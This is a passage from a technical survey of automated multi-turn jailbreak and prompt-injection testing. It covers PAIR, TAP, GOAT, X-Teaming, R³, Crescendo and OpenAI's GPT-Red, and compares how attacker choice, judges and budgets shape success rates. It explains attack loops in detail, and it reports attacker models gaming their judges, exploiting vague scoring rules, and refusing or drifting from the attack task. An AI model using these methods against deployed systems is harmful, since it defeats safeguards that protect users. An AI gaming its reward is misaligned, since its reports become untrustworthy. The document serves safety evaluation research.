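Crescendomation follows one line of conversation and can go back one step at a time. Other programs search more widely, but they look for a single message instead of a conversation.

PAIR, the single-message refinement method from Chao and colleagues, runs up to 30 separate lines of attack at once, with up to three tries in each, so it sends at most 90 messages per goal. The target never sees earlier attempts, so the program never has to delete a refusal.

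Chao and colleagues chose many short lines after testing longer ones against Vicuna, an early open model. The first or second message in a line was the most likely to succeed, and further tries added less and less. In lines of more than 50 messages, results got worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself, even though it had the full record of its failures.

The lines in PAIR never exchange information, so the program spends as much on a hopeless one as on a promising one. TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, adds a way to choose between them. Each round has four steps:

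1. The attacker writes four new versions of every message still in the running.
2. A judge discards versions that no longer ask for what the goal requires.
3. The program sends the rest to the target, each in an empty conversation, and the judge scores the replies from 1 to 10.
4. If none scores 10, the program keeps the ten best messages for the next round.

The search lasts up to ten rounds. Once it is keeping ten messages, each round produces forty new versions. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that TAP becomes PAIR if it produces only one version per message and discards none.

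They tested what each addition contributed, using 50 requests and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as the target:

| Version of TAP | Requests that succeeded | Average messages to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42 of 50 | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic messages | 36 of 50 | 55.4 |
| With one new version instead of four | 24 of 50 | 33.1 |

Writing several versions made a large difference. The one-version program still did much worse when the researchers ran it 40 times and counted a success if any run worked. Discarding off-topic messages mainly saved queries. The gap of six successes is small enough that chance could explain part of it, but Mehrotra and colleagues plausibly suggest that off-topic messages can take up the ten places and push out useful ones.

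A program could apply the same idea to conversations by copying the target's history at some turn and continuing each copy separately. Backtracking is the form of this that takes the least compute, since it keeps only one copy and tries another message only when one fails. But it doesn't test whether a different acceptable message at an earlier turn would have led to a better result.

### Planning and judging within a conversation

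Crescendomation makes several model calls at every turn because separate judges check for refusals, score the reply and review the score. In GOAT, developed at Meta and described in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024), the attacker does all of this itself during the conversation.

At each turn, GOAT's attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy, and the next message. The program sends the target only the message and keeps the rest in the attacker's history. The attacker's instructions list seven techniques to choose from or combine. The tester can add a technique by describing it in the instructions, without retraining the attacker.

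A judge reads the replies only after the conversation has ended. According to Pavlova and colleagues, this approach needs a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. But the program runs to its turn limit even if the target fails immediately, and nothing corrects the attacker if its assessment of its progress is wrong. The researchers also report that an attacker sometimes responds to its chosen strategy instead of carrying it out.

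GOAT never deletes anything from the target's history, so the attacker has to continue with any refusal still in the conversation. GOAT is therefore closer to a user who can't edit earlier messages, while Crescendomation is closer to one who can edit them or who controls the history.

Pavlova and colleagues compared GOAT with their own version of Crescendo, giving both the same attacker model and at most five requests to the target. GOAT had the higher success rate against all five targets, which were now outdated Llama and GPT models. But five turns is half of Crescendomation's usual ten, and the researchers found that Crescendo took more turns to reach its best results. They chose five so that conversations would fit into the 4,096 tokens, or pieces of text, that the smallest target could process. The experiment is good evidence that GOAT is better in very short conversations, but it does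 not show which is better when both have as many turns as they can use.

X-Teaming, from Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, goes the other way and divides the attacker's work between several components:

- The planner writes up to 50 different plans for each goal before any conversation starts. Each includes an outline of the turns.
- The attacker follows one plan and writes the messages, taking into account the conversation and the scores so far.
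- The verifier, which is the judge, scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance).
- The optimizer rewrites a message when the score is lower than at the turn before.

If the score stays level or rises, the conversation moves on to the next step of the plan. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, usually seven, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far. The run succeeds as soon as a reply scores 5.

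Crescendomation's runs all start from the same instructions and differ mostly by chance. X-Teaming addresses this limitation by planning different runs in advance. Crescendomation also rewrites a message only after a refusal, while X-Teaming does so whenever the target becomes less forthcoming, even if it is still answering politely.

Rahman and colleagues tested the optimizer on a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training against multi-turn attacks. Without the optimizer, the program succeeded on 70.7% of goals. One rewrite raised this to 92.7% and two raised it to 97.6%, but three or four gave 90.2%. The percentages fit a set of 41 goals, so the first increase is nine goals and the later drop is three, which could easily be chance. The increase is harder to dismiss as chance, but each rewrite also gives the program another try, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from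 better messages.

### What memory of refusals adds

The backtracking test on GPT-4 varied what the target could see but not the attacker's memory, while Novikova and colleagues varied both in *Reject, Remember, Retry*.

Their program, R³, gives the attacker a short summary instead of a transcript. Another language model updates the summary after every turn, noting what the attacker tried, how the target responded and which approaches might still work. A judge scores how much harmful content each reply reveals, from 0 to 100. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history but keeps a note in the summary of the exchange and why it failed. R³ therefore rejects many replies that are not refusals. Each run allows ten turns and ten retries, or at most twenty messages.

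To find out which part of this mattered, the researchers removed one piece at a time. They used 15 goals with Llama 3 8B as the target and 90 with GPT-4o, made five runs at each goal, and averaged the two any-success rates:

| What the program does with a failed exchange | Any-success rate |
|---|---|
| Deletes it for the target and notes it in the attacker's summary | 51.1% |
| Deletes it for the target and gives the attacker the judge's explanation, without a summary | 48.3% |
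| Deletes it for both | 36.1% |
| Leaves it in the target's history and notes it in the attacker's summary | 35.6% |

The gain of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points appeared only when the program deleted failed exchanges from the target's conversation and kept them in the attacker's record. Either step alone had almost no benefit. This agrees with the older test on GPT-4, where the attacker always had its record and deletion helped on the difficult goals.

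The form of the memory seems to matter much less. The summary scored 2.8 points higher than a plain explanation, which is less than the value of one goal on the smaller benchmark. That benchmark has 15 goals and counts for half the average, so each goal is worth 3.3 points. Even the larger gap amounts to only a handful of goals on that benchmark, or a smaller change on both. The study also used one family of attackers, one judge and targets that were already old in 2026.

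R³ had a higher any-success rate than Crescendo in most of the main comparisons, but those results probably understate what Crescendo can do. Novikova and colleagues describe Crescendo's attacker as seeing the same shortened history as the target, with no information about refused messages. The original Crescendo paper states that the attacker keeps refused messages, marked as refused, and its published algorithm adds every message to the attacker's history before checking for a refusal. The version Novikova and colleagues tested therefore seems to lack the feature they were studying, the attacker's memory of refusals. The experiment in the table avoids this problem because it compares only versions of R³. Of the four versions, the one that gives the attacker an explanation but no summary is the closest to the real Crescendomation.

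The results also show that using scores to decide what to delete can stall a run. About half of R³'s messages ended in rejection, and most runs that lasted more than one turn used up all their retries. When a reply scored above 80 without achieving the goal, hardly any later reply could beat it, so the program kept rejecting them. Only 8.7% of these runs went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of runs whose best score was between 40 and 60. The goals in the two groups may have differed, but the rule makes such stalls likely. Novikova and colleagues suggest rejecting a reply only when its score falls back into the lowest range, but they had not yet tested this. Crescendomation avoids the problem because it deletes only refusals, though it keeps polite answers that lead nowhere.

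A short summary can also cause the attacker to drift from its goal. In some failed runs, the attacker kept changing the subject, and the summary recorded the new subject as the promising direction, at the expense of the original goal. In the password example, the attacker could have a long, friendly conversation about gardening, with good notes on every turn, and stop trying to get the password.

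## Choosing the attacker model, and the bias it brings

If the attacker model spends a whole run talking about gardening, the run counts as a failed attack, just as it would if the target had resisted ten well-aimed messages. Much of a red-teaming program's evaluator bias therefore comes from the attacker model.

### Prompted, fine-tuned and trained attackers

The simplest attacker is a general-purpose model with written instructions, as in PAIR and Crescendomation. It needs no training, and the tester can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out. Other teams can repeat the test if they have the instructions and the same version of the model.

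The main drawback is that most of these models refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack often looks like one. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary tests. Testers can avoid this by using a model that doesn't refuse, such as an open model retrained to comply or a "helpful-only" version that a developer keeps for internal use.

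In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several uncensored models with attackers they had trained, and concluded that uncensored models do not automatically attack well. Removing refusals changes what a model will write but gives it no practice in finding another model's weaknesses.

Fine-tuning gives the attacker examples to imitate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced HARM in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. They trained its attacker, a small Llama 2 model, on the human testers' conversations in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset. The attacker learned to write the human side, whereas chatbots usually learn to write the assistant's replies. For a second version, they had the attacker write several messages at each turn, kept the one that drew the least safe reply, and trained the attacker further on the kept messages.

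They then compared both versions with GPT-3.5-turbo, which had only written instructions. Each attacker held five-turn conversations with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the researchers counted how often the target went from a safe reply to a much less safe one. GPT-3.5-turbo did better than the first fine-tuned version but worse than the second. Its questions tended to be mechanical, and it often changed the subject after a refusal, while the fine-tuned attackers stayed on topic.

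These models are now outdated, and the second version had an advantage because it had already practised on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the comparison still shows that a small model trained only to imitate people can do worse than a general model with good instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes its own messages, a judge scores the results, and training makes high-scoring messages more likely, so the attacker can learn approaches that aren't in any examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers first on single messages and then on conversations, where the attacker saw each reply and received a score for each turn. They contrast this with an earlier method in which the attacker wrote all its turns in advance. In a post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI says that trial and error resembles how human attackers adapt, and that an attacker built on a leading model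 improves whenever that model does.

A trained attacker may learn only to satisfy the judge it trained with. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested this by giving trained attackers unfamiliar goals and scoring them with garak's detectors instead of the language-model judge used in training. The trained attackers still did better than Qwen3-8B working from instructions alone. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, so the result doesn't show that training a small attacker is better than prompting a strong one.

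For most teams, a capable general model that doesn't refuse is a sensible starting point. Fine-tuning suits teams with good transcripts from their own testers. Reinforcement learning suits developers who can query the target many thousands of times and have a judge they trust, because the attacker can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

### The gap in ability between attacker and target

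In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets to measure how much the choice of general model matters. They first removed the refusals from 22 open models, so that unwillingness to attack would not affect the results. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now superseded. They tested each pair on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request, using methods that included PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, and kept the result of the best method.

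To measure ability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often on average, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. For any one target, the success rate depended on the gap between the two scores:

```
gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)
logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

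where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

The logit turns a percentage into a number without upper or lower limits, which produces an S-shaped curve when converted back. The values 1.73 and −0.79 are medians across the targets, leaving out a few that fitted poorly. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. For that attacker, the formula gives these success rates:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
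|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

This complicates using a fixed program to track a product over time. If a developer keeps the same attacker model for three years while its chatbots become more capable, the attack success rate will probably fall even if the developer does no further safety work. The product will have become more resistant to that attacker model, but real attackers will have switched to better models, and the success rate will not show how the product fares against them. It is better to keep the old attacker model for continuity and add a current one at each release.

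The curve is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, so a target's resistance depends on more than its ability. MMLU-Pro also doesn't test persuasion. An attacker's success correlated most closely with its scores on the social-science questions, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight helps. But better models tend to score higher on everything, so the correlation is weak evidence about which skill matters.

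Panfilov and colleagues also warn that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its test score suggests. For example, in *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) trained an attacker based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. It succeeded on 41% of goals within five turns against GPT-5.4-mini, a far more capable model. The two experiments used different judges and budgets, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a tester shouldn't rule out a small attacker based on general ability alone.

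The choice of attacker can also distort comparisons between methods. When Panfilov and colleagues gave every method the same attackers and query budget, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on the more robust targets. They attribute Crescendo's original success to its attacker, GPT-4, which was very capable for the time.

### Refusing to attack, and losing the thread

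*ADVERSA* is a small study that reports its attacker's failures more openly than most. To avoid GPT-4's refusals, Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples of attack messages. The attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten turns, one for each combination of five goals and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The same three models judged every reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a conversation counted as a success if the median score was at least 4.

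Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three of them on the first turn and one on the second. In the other 11, scores varied for the first few turns and then mostly settled at 1 or 2. The conference version of *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, gives the score for every turn, which shows differences that a success-or-failure verdict would miss. On one malicious-code goal, Claude's scores were 3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1. On another, GPT-5.2 scored 2 on all ten turns. Both models resisted by the study's definition, but Claude gave partial information on the four turns scored 3.

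The steady decline in scores could mean that the targets became more cautious as the attack went on, or that the attacker got worse. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker began to abandon its goal after about 15 turns and copy the target's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this *attacker drift* and attributes it to the training examples, which were single messages. In a long conversation, the attacker's input fills up with polite, cooperative text from the target, and the attacker continues in the same style.

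Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to compliment the target or imitate its tone. This reduced the problem, but an attacker trained only on single-message attacks is still likely to be most effective on the first turn. The early successes are therefore poor evidence that conversation adds little.

The attacker also refused three times to write a message, always in conversations with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley points out that each refusal uses up a turn without testing the target, which makes the target look stronger. The effect was probably small, since Gemini faced 38 attacks in 41 turns. Two attacks succeeded against Claude and one against Gemini, which is too few to rank the models, with only one conversation for each goal.

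The judges often disagreed. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave the same score on 60% of turns, Gemini and GPT-5.2 on 52%, and Claude and Gemini on 41%. About 40% of all scores were 1 and 45% were 2, so two judges picking scores at random in those proportions would agree on roughly 38% of turns. Most disagreements were over whether a refusal was flat or polite, and all three judges gave at least 4 to each of the four successes. The verdicts on success are therefore much more reliable than the small changes in score between turns.

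Self-censorship by the attacker is harder to notice in a transcript than an outright refusal, which reads like a chatbot declining a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that reasoning models with safety training often recognised the task as adversarial and held back. The only sign may be a vague or harmless message, so it helps to save the attacker's reasoning as well. Training a model to attack does not always stop it from refusing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learned to play both attacker and defender. The Llama version sometimes refused to attack, while Qwen versions did so less than 0.11% of the time.

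A tester can check for drift by reading the attacker's last few messages without the replies. If the goal isn't clear from them, the attacker has probably drifted from it. A language model can do the same check on every run. The tester should report how many runs contained a refusal or drifted, along with the success rate.

### Repeating one approach

An attacker that stays on its goal can still test very little if it makes nearly the same attempt every time. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Reinforcement learning can make the repetition worse, and the arithmetic of one common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why.

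The attacker writes a group of messages for the same goal, say 16. A message earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```
adjustment = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

If four of the 16 messages work, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an adjustment of about +1.73, which makes similar messages more likely, and each failure gets about −0.58. These adjustments are the same whether or not the four successes resemble one another. If three used one approach and the fourth used another, the common approach gets three times the total upward adjustment, becomes even more common in the next group, and can eventually replace the others.

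Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss of variety in three training runs with a mid-sized Qwen attacker and a small defending model. After each update, the attacker wrote eight messages for each of 26 goals. A text-embedding model converted each message into a list of numbers, with similar messages getting similar lists. Tava then averaged the distances between messages written for the same goal and divided this average by the untrained attacker's average. A result of 1 means the attacker kept all its original variety.

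After 24 updates, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of goals on which the attacker's first message worked had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. A team watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. In two runs, variety rose at first and fell later, so an early check could also have missed the problem. The experiment covered only single messages and one pair of models, and Tava decided when to stop partly after seeing interim results. However, the three runs agree closely.

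Researchers have tried several ways to make attacks more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added a reward for variety, which sometimes produced a better attacker and sometimes made training collapse. Belaire and colleagues used one model to choose a strategy for each turn and another to write the message. On a similar measure of distance between texts, their attacker scored 0.92, compared with 0.55 for the message-writer alone and 0.31 for PAIR. The measure is imperfect, since two messages can express the same idea in different words, but adding the strategy-chooser raised the score by a large amount.

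A tester can detect repetition by comparing the attacker's messages for twenty different goals and finding the same message with a few nouns changed. It is rarely visible in a single transcript. An attacker this repetitive can have a high success rate until a developer blocks its one approach, and then a rate near zero, even though all the target model's other weaknesses remain.

### Succeeding by breaking the rules

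Some apparent successes depend on something a real attacker could not do, or on a scoring mistake. Suppose the attacker's instructions in the password example accidentally include the word, "marigold". The attacker asks the chatbot to check the spelling of "marigold", and the judge records a success because the word appears in the reply, even though the chatbot has revealed nothing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a related failure when they trained attackers on conversations. The attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. These messages looked like finished documents, with headings, numbered lists or code, and the researchers scored them zero for quality.

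Training makes these shortcuts more serious because the attacker will repeat whatever earns a reward. The remedy is to specify in advance what the attacker may see and change, and to reject any success that breaks those limits. OpenAI built such checks into GPT‑Red's training.

### GPT-Red

GPT‑Red mainly tests AI agents for prompt injection. Its *threat model*, the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, lets it change one piece of untrusted material that the agent will read, such as a search result, an email or a few downloaded files. GPT‑Red can't change the user's instructions or how the agent's tools work. According to OpenAI's technical paper, it usually sees the user's latest message and the original material before changing it.

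GPT‑Red can also test draft attacks on the target before submitting one. It saves a draft in a file and passes it to the defender_model tool, which puts the text in the permitted place and runs the target. The tool returns what the target did, feedback from judges, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text. Few outside attackers would get that much information about a commercial product. GPT‑Red can then edit the draft or write code to test many versions at once.

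#### Seven steps of self-play

OpenAI started from GPT‑5.5 and trained GPT‑Red by *self-play*, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. Each cycle has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, including its conversation and files, and a defending model.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert text and sets the attacker's goal.
3. The attacker tries out drafts with the tool and submits one attack. The program discards the trial conversations.
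4. The program checks whether the attack is valid, and gives it a reward of zero if not.
5. It inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. It scores both models. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. The validity checks in step 4 use both ordinary code and language models. For example, they may reject an attack that is too long or doesn't match the format of the material it replaces. In tests of harmful requests, the program also rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask the target to rework it.

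OpenAI reports that, even with these validity checks, its attackers commonly exploited unclear wording in the rules, where the scoring code counted a violation that a person might dispute. The checks therefore reduce the need for people to read successful transcripts but don't remove it.

OpenAI used many defenders because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow group of attacks. With several robust defenders, the attacker had to find out what worked on each. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. OpenAI also found that when the defender stayed fixed during training, the attacker learned a narrower range of attacks and did worse against unfamiliar models.

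#### Queries in sequence or independent tries

To measure the value of the defender_model tool on its own, OpenAI gave it to a helpful-only model without attack training. The model attacked a GPT‑5-series target on tasks from IH-Challenge, either by writing independent attacks or by making the same number of queries in sequence and learning from each. Working in sequence had a higher success rate, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

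Chao and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023, when PAIR's attacker got stuck in long sequences of refinements and did better with many short ones. Newer models may make better use of a long record of failures, but the studies also had different goals and targets.

In either case, GPT‑Red mostly refines a single attack instead of holding a conversation, since the target keeps no record of the trial attempts. Some training tasks let it build an attack over several turns, but OpenAI acknowledges that GPT‑Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on requests for forbidden content. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about prompt injection than about the long conversations that Crescendomation and GOAT test.

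#### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI compared GPT‑Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. It rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT‑Red write new ones against the same target, GPT‑5.1. The paper charts the results, and OpenAI's announcement says that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without querying the target, and much better when it could use the tool.

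The 13% figure is ambiguous. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, but the paper refers to average attack success rates. If it is an average over all the attacks people submitted, the share of scenarios that at least one person broke could be far higher. OpenAI cautions that GPT‑Red is not universally better than people, who may think of kinds of attack that it would not generate.

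A separate test shows more clearly what the special training added. GPT‑Red and GPT‑5.5 each made three attempts at a set of ten data-theft tasks, with the same tools and against the same coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT‑Red kept making progress on the hard ones after GPT‑5.5 stalled. A prompted model may be enough for a team that only needs to find the easy failures.

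#### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, and had used attacks from GPT‑Red's weaker predecessors to train earlier models. To check whether the model had learned to resist attacks it wasn't trained on, the researchers sorted one set of attacks by how often each worked, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back whole categories of task from training.

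The results vary widely between tests. GPT‑5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections, and GPT‑Red's success rate in the rebuilt competition fell below 4%. But on the tests that OpenAI had held back, GPT‑5.6 failed on between 11% and just under 50% of attacks. Those tests included attacks chosen for their strength, so a higher failure rate is expected.

Most of these tests also used attacks by GPT‑Red, which OpenAI had trained GPT‑5.6 to resist. If GPT‑Red rarely succeeds, that may be partly because the two models have adapted to each other. OpenAI also included human attacks from the 2025 competition, and none succeeded, but people had written them for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT‑5.6. New attackers, human or automated, would provide a more independent test.

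### Running several attackers on the same goals

The most practical check on attacker bias is to run several different attackers and report how much their results differ. Belaire and colleagues compared their own attacker with seven published ones: PAIR, HARM, X-Teaming, Ferret, WildTeaming, MTSA and APRT. All eight pursued HarmBench goals for up to five turns, and the target saw the whole conversation.

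| Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues' attacker | 62.5% | 41.0% |
| X-Teaming | 41.0% | 2.0% |
| MTSA | 28.4% | 8.0% |
| Ferret | 23.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 22.6% | 0% |
| HARM | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| APRT | 14.2% | 0% |
| WildTeaming | 10.3% | 0% |

A developer who tested GPT‑5.4-mini with any of four of these attackers would have found no failures. The comparison between targets also depends on the attacker. With X-Teaming, GPT‑5.4-mini looks far safer than Llama 3.1 8B, but with HARM the two look about equally safe.

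The table is better evidence that attackers differ than that Belaire and colleagues built the best one. They trained their attacker to maximise a safety classifier's estimate of harm, which would help it if a similar classifier scored the results. Five turns is also very few for some of the other attackers, including PAIR.

A team can run a smaller version of this check with three attackers. They should come from different model families and use different methods, since two versions of the same model may share blind spots, and at least one should be about as capable as the target. All three need the same goals, turn limit, judge and access to the target's history. If money is short, making fewer runs with each attacker is better than dropping one, because extra runs don't reduce bias.

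Suppose three attackers try to get 20 passwords out of the chatbot. They obtain 12, 8 and 3 passwords respectively, and 15 different ones in total. The team should report the range, from 15% to 60%, and the combined figure of 75%. An average of 38% would hide how much the attackers' results differ and that most of the passwords are vulnerable. The team should also read the third attacker's transcripts, since its low rate may come from the attacker refusing the task or drifting away from it.

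When the team compares two chatbots, it should check whether all three attackers rank them the same way. If they don't, the ranking depends on the attacker. Even the combined figure is only a minimum, because a stronger attacker might extract the remaining five passwords. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red, the strongest known attacker, for internal use, so most teams can't include it in their comparisons.

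## Setting the budget of turns, retries and restarts

Any attack success rate depends on the *search budget*, which is the number of turns, retries, restarts and queries the attacker may use for each goal. Three attackers together got 15 of the 20 passwords out of the chatbot, but they might have got all 20 if each had been allowed twice as many messages.

### Four ways to use more messages

A program can use extra messages in four ways, and each suits a different kind of real attacker:

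| What the program does | Who could do the same |
|---|---|
| Continues one conversation for more turns | A patient user with one account |
| Deletes a failed exchange and retries the turn | A user who can edit messages, or who supplies the history through the programming interface |
| Starts a new conversation after a failure | A user whose past conversations the provider ignores |
| Runs many conversations at once | An attacker with a script or many accounts |

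Suppose the chatbot guarding "marigold" belongs to a bank. Customers have to log in, the bank keeps the conversation history, and it suspends an account after three refused requests for secrets. A realistic simulation of an ordinary customer is one long conversation without deletions that ends at the third refusal. A test with 50 restarts would simulate a criminal with dozens of accounts. If the bank put the same chatbot on a public page without a login, anyone could restart 50 times.

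The maximum number of messages a program can send for one goal is the number of runs, times the turns per run, times the attempts per turn (the first try plus any retries). Ten runs of five turns, with up to three retries per turn, allow 200 messages. A paper that reports only "five turns" omits the runs and retries that account for most of this budget.

Long conversations also take more compute than short ones with the same total number of messages, because the target reprocesses the earlier exchanges at every turn. It reprocesses 45 exchanges over one ten-turn conversation (0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to 9), compared with 20 over two five-turn conversations.

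Published programs also differ in how many attempts they allow. According to *TRACE* (2026), the released versions of X-Teaming and Crescendo make three attempts at each goal, while ICON makes up to six and stops at the first success.

A single attempt can involve many queries. *Tempest* (2025) describes a program that follows several branches of a conversation at once. Its success rate rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. The paper compares a single attempt by Tempest, which succeeded on 92% to 100% of goals, with ten attempts by Crescendo (71% to 80%) and GOAT (88% to 92%). But Tempest's single attempt took 44 to 52 queries per success, not far below the 60 that the other two used for all ten attempts. Tempest still did better, but by much less than a comparison of one attempt with ten suggests.

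### Five loops with the same budget

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five attacker loops in a common framework to find out how much of a loop's reported success comes from its budget. The loops were Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and ActorBreaker. They ran each loop on 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, all now superseded. Qwen-2.5-32B was the attacker throughout, and GPT-4o did all the judging, with different instructions for each judge.

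Each loop ran with a large budget and a small one. The large budget followed the loop's original design, with a cap of 50 messages per goal. For example, X-Teaming could try ten plans, and Crescendo could retry each turn ten times. The small budget allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both budgets capped conversations at five turns, so the experiment measures the value of retries, restarts and alternative plans, not of longer conversations.

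The researchers first counted successes according to each loop's own judge. They then had three judges score the same replies and counted a success only if all three agreed. These are the results against GPT-5:

| Loop | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
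| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% with the small budget, which allowed it one plan and no restarts. Requiring all three judges to agree lowered the rate further, to 25.2%. This second drop was fairly small, partly because X-Teaming's own judge was the strictest of the three.

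With the smaller budget, FITD's success rate fell only from 71.1% to 65.4%, but requiring all the judges to agree cut it to 7.6%. The high rate came almost entirely from FITD's own judge. CoA's judge was about as lenient in general, but it accepted less than half as many of FITD's replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may fit that attack too closely.

Crescendo had the lowest rate at first, 24.1%, and the second highest at the end, 18.3%. Its rate hardly changed with the budget, and the rise to 24.8% is probably due to chance. Crescendo retries only after a refusal and had no restarts even under the large budget, so it had few ways to use 50 messages.

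The measured gain from a larger budget also depends on the judge. The large budget added 35 points when CoA's own judge scored the attacks, but less than 10 when all three judges had to agree. More messages give an attacker more chances to succeed, but also more chances to get a reply that a lenient judge will wrongly count as a success.

The gap between the best and worst loops is 57 points in the first column and 18 in the last, so most of the apparent difference between these loops came from the test conditions. The final order is less certain, because X-Teaming leads Crescendo by only about a dozen goals and Crescendo came first against the other three targets.

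The final column is also somewhat unfair to FITD and CoA. Both stop as soon as their own judge reports a success, so they never use their remaining messages to get a reply that a stricter judge would accept. They might have done better if they had used the strict judge from the start. Crescendo was also at a disadvantage, because five turns is half its usual limit.

#### The part that mattered most

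Zhang and colleagues next swapped parts between the loops. They started with Crescendo, used GPT-4o as the target and allowed 20 messages per goal. Replacing the part that writes the messages had the largest effect, and success fell substantially whichever loop the replacement came from. Replacing the rules for rewriting a failed message, or for deciding when to retry or move on, had moderate effects.

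Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three loops plan their messages in advance. This may explain why those two did best, though the loops differ in other ways. The researchers had to simplify some parts to make them fit together, so those parts may work better in their original loops. For instance, they replaced CoA's ability to go back to earlier turns with a plain retry.

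Another test compares X-Teaming's prepared plans with Crescendo's fixed strategy over repeated runs, keeping the rest of the loop the same. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs. The prepared plans caught up more slowly, and both ended at about the same rate. A team that wants more restarts may therefore not need to write new plans for them.

### Whether conversation helps, or only extra tries

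A longer conversation gives an attacker both more context and more tries. Many papers compare a conversation with a single message and attribute the whole difference to the conversation, without accounting for the extra tries.

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) report in *AutoAdv* that their attacker succeeded on 86% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B with up to five turns and 35% with one. They attribute the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and steer the conversation. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries would do worse, because an attacker that fails on a hard goal is likely to fail on it again. Even so, the result can't show how much the conversation added, because the multi-turn attacker could send five times as many messages.

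In a revised version from November 2025, Reddy and colleagues report a 95% success rate within six turns, a 24% improvement over a single turn. A single message must therefore have succeeded at least 71% of the time, about double the earlier figure, so the apparent benefit of conversation shrank. The scoring was also generous, because the revised paper's formula counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success unless it gets the lowest mark for both persuasiveness and detail.

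#### Asking the same thing fifty times

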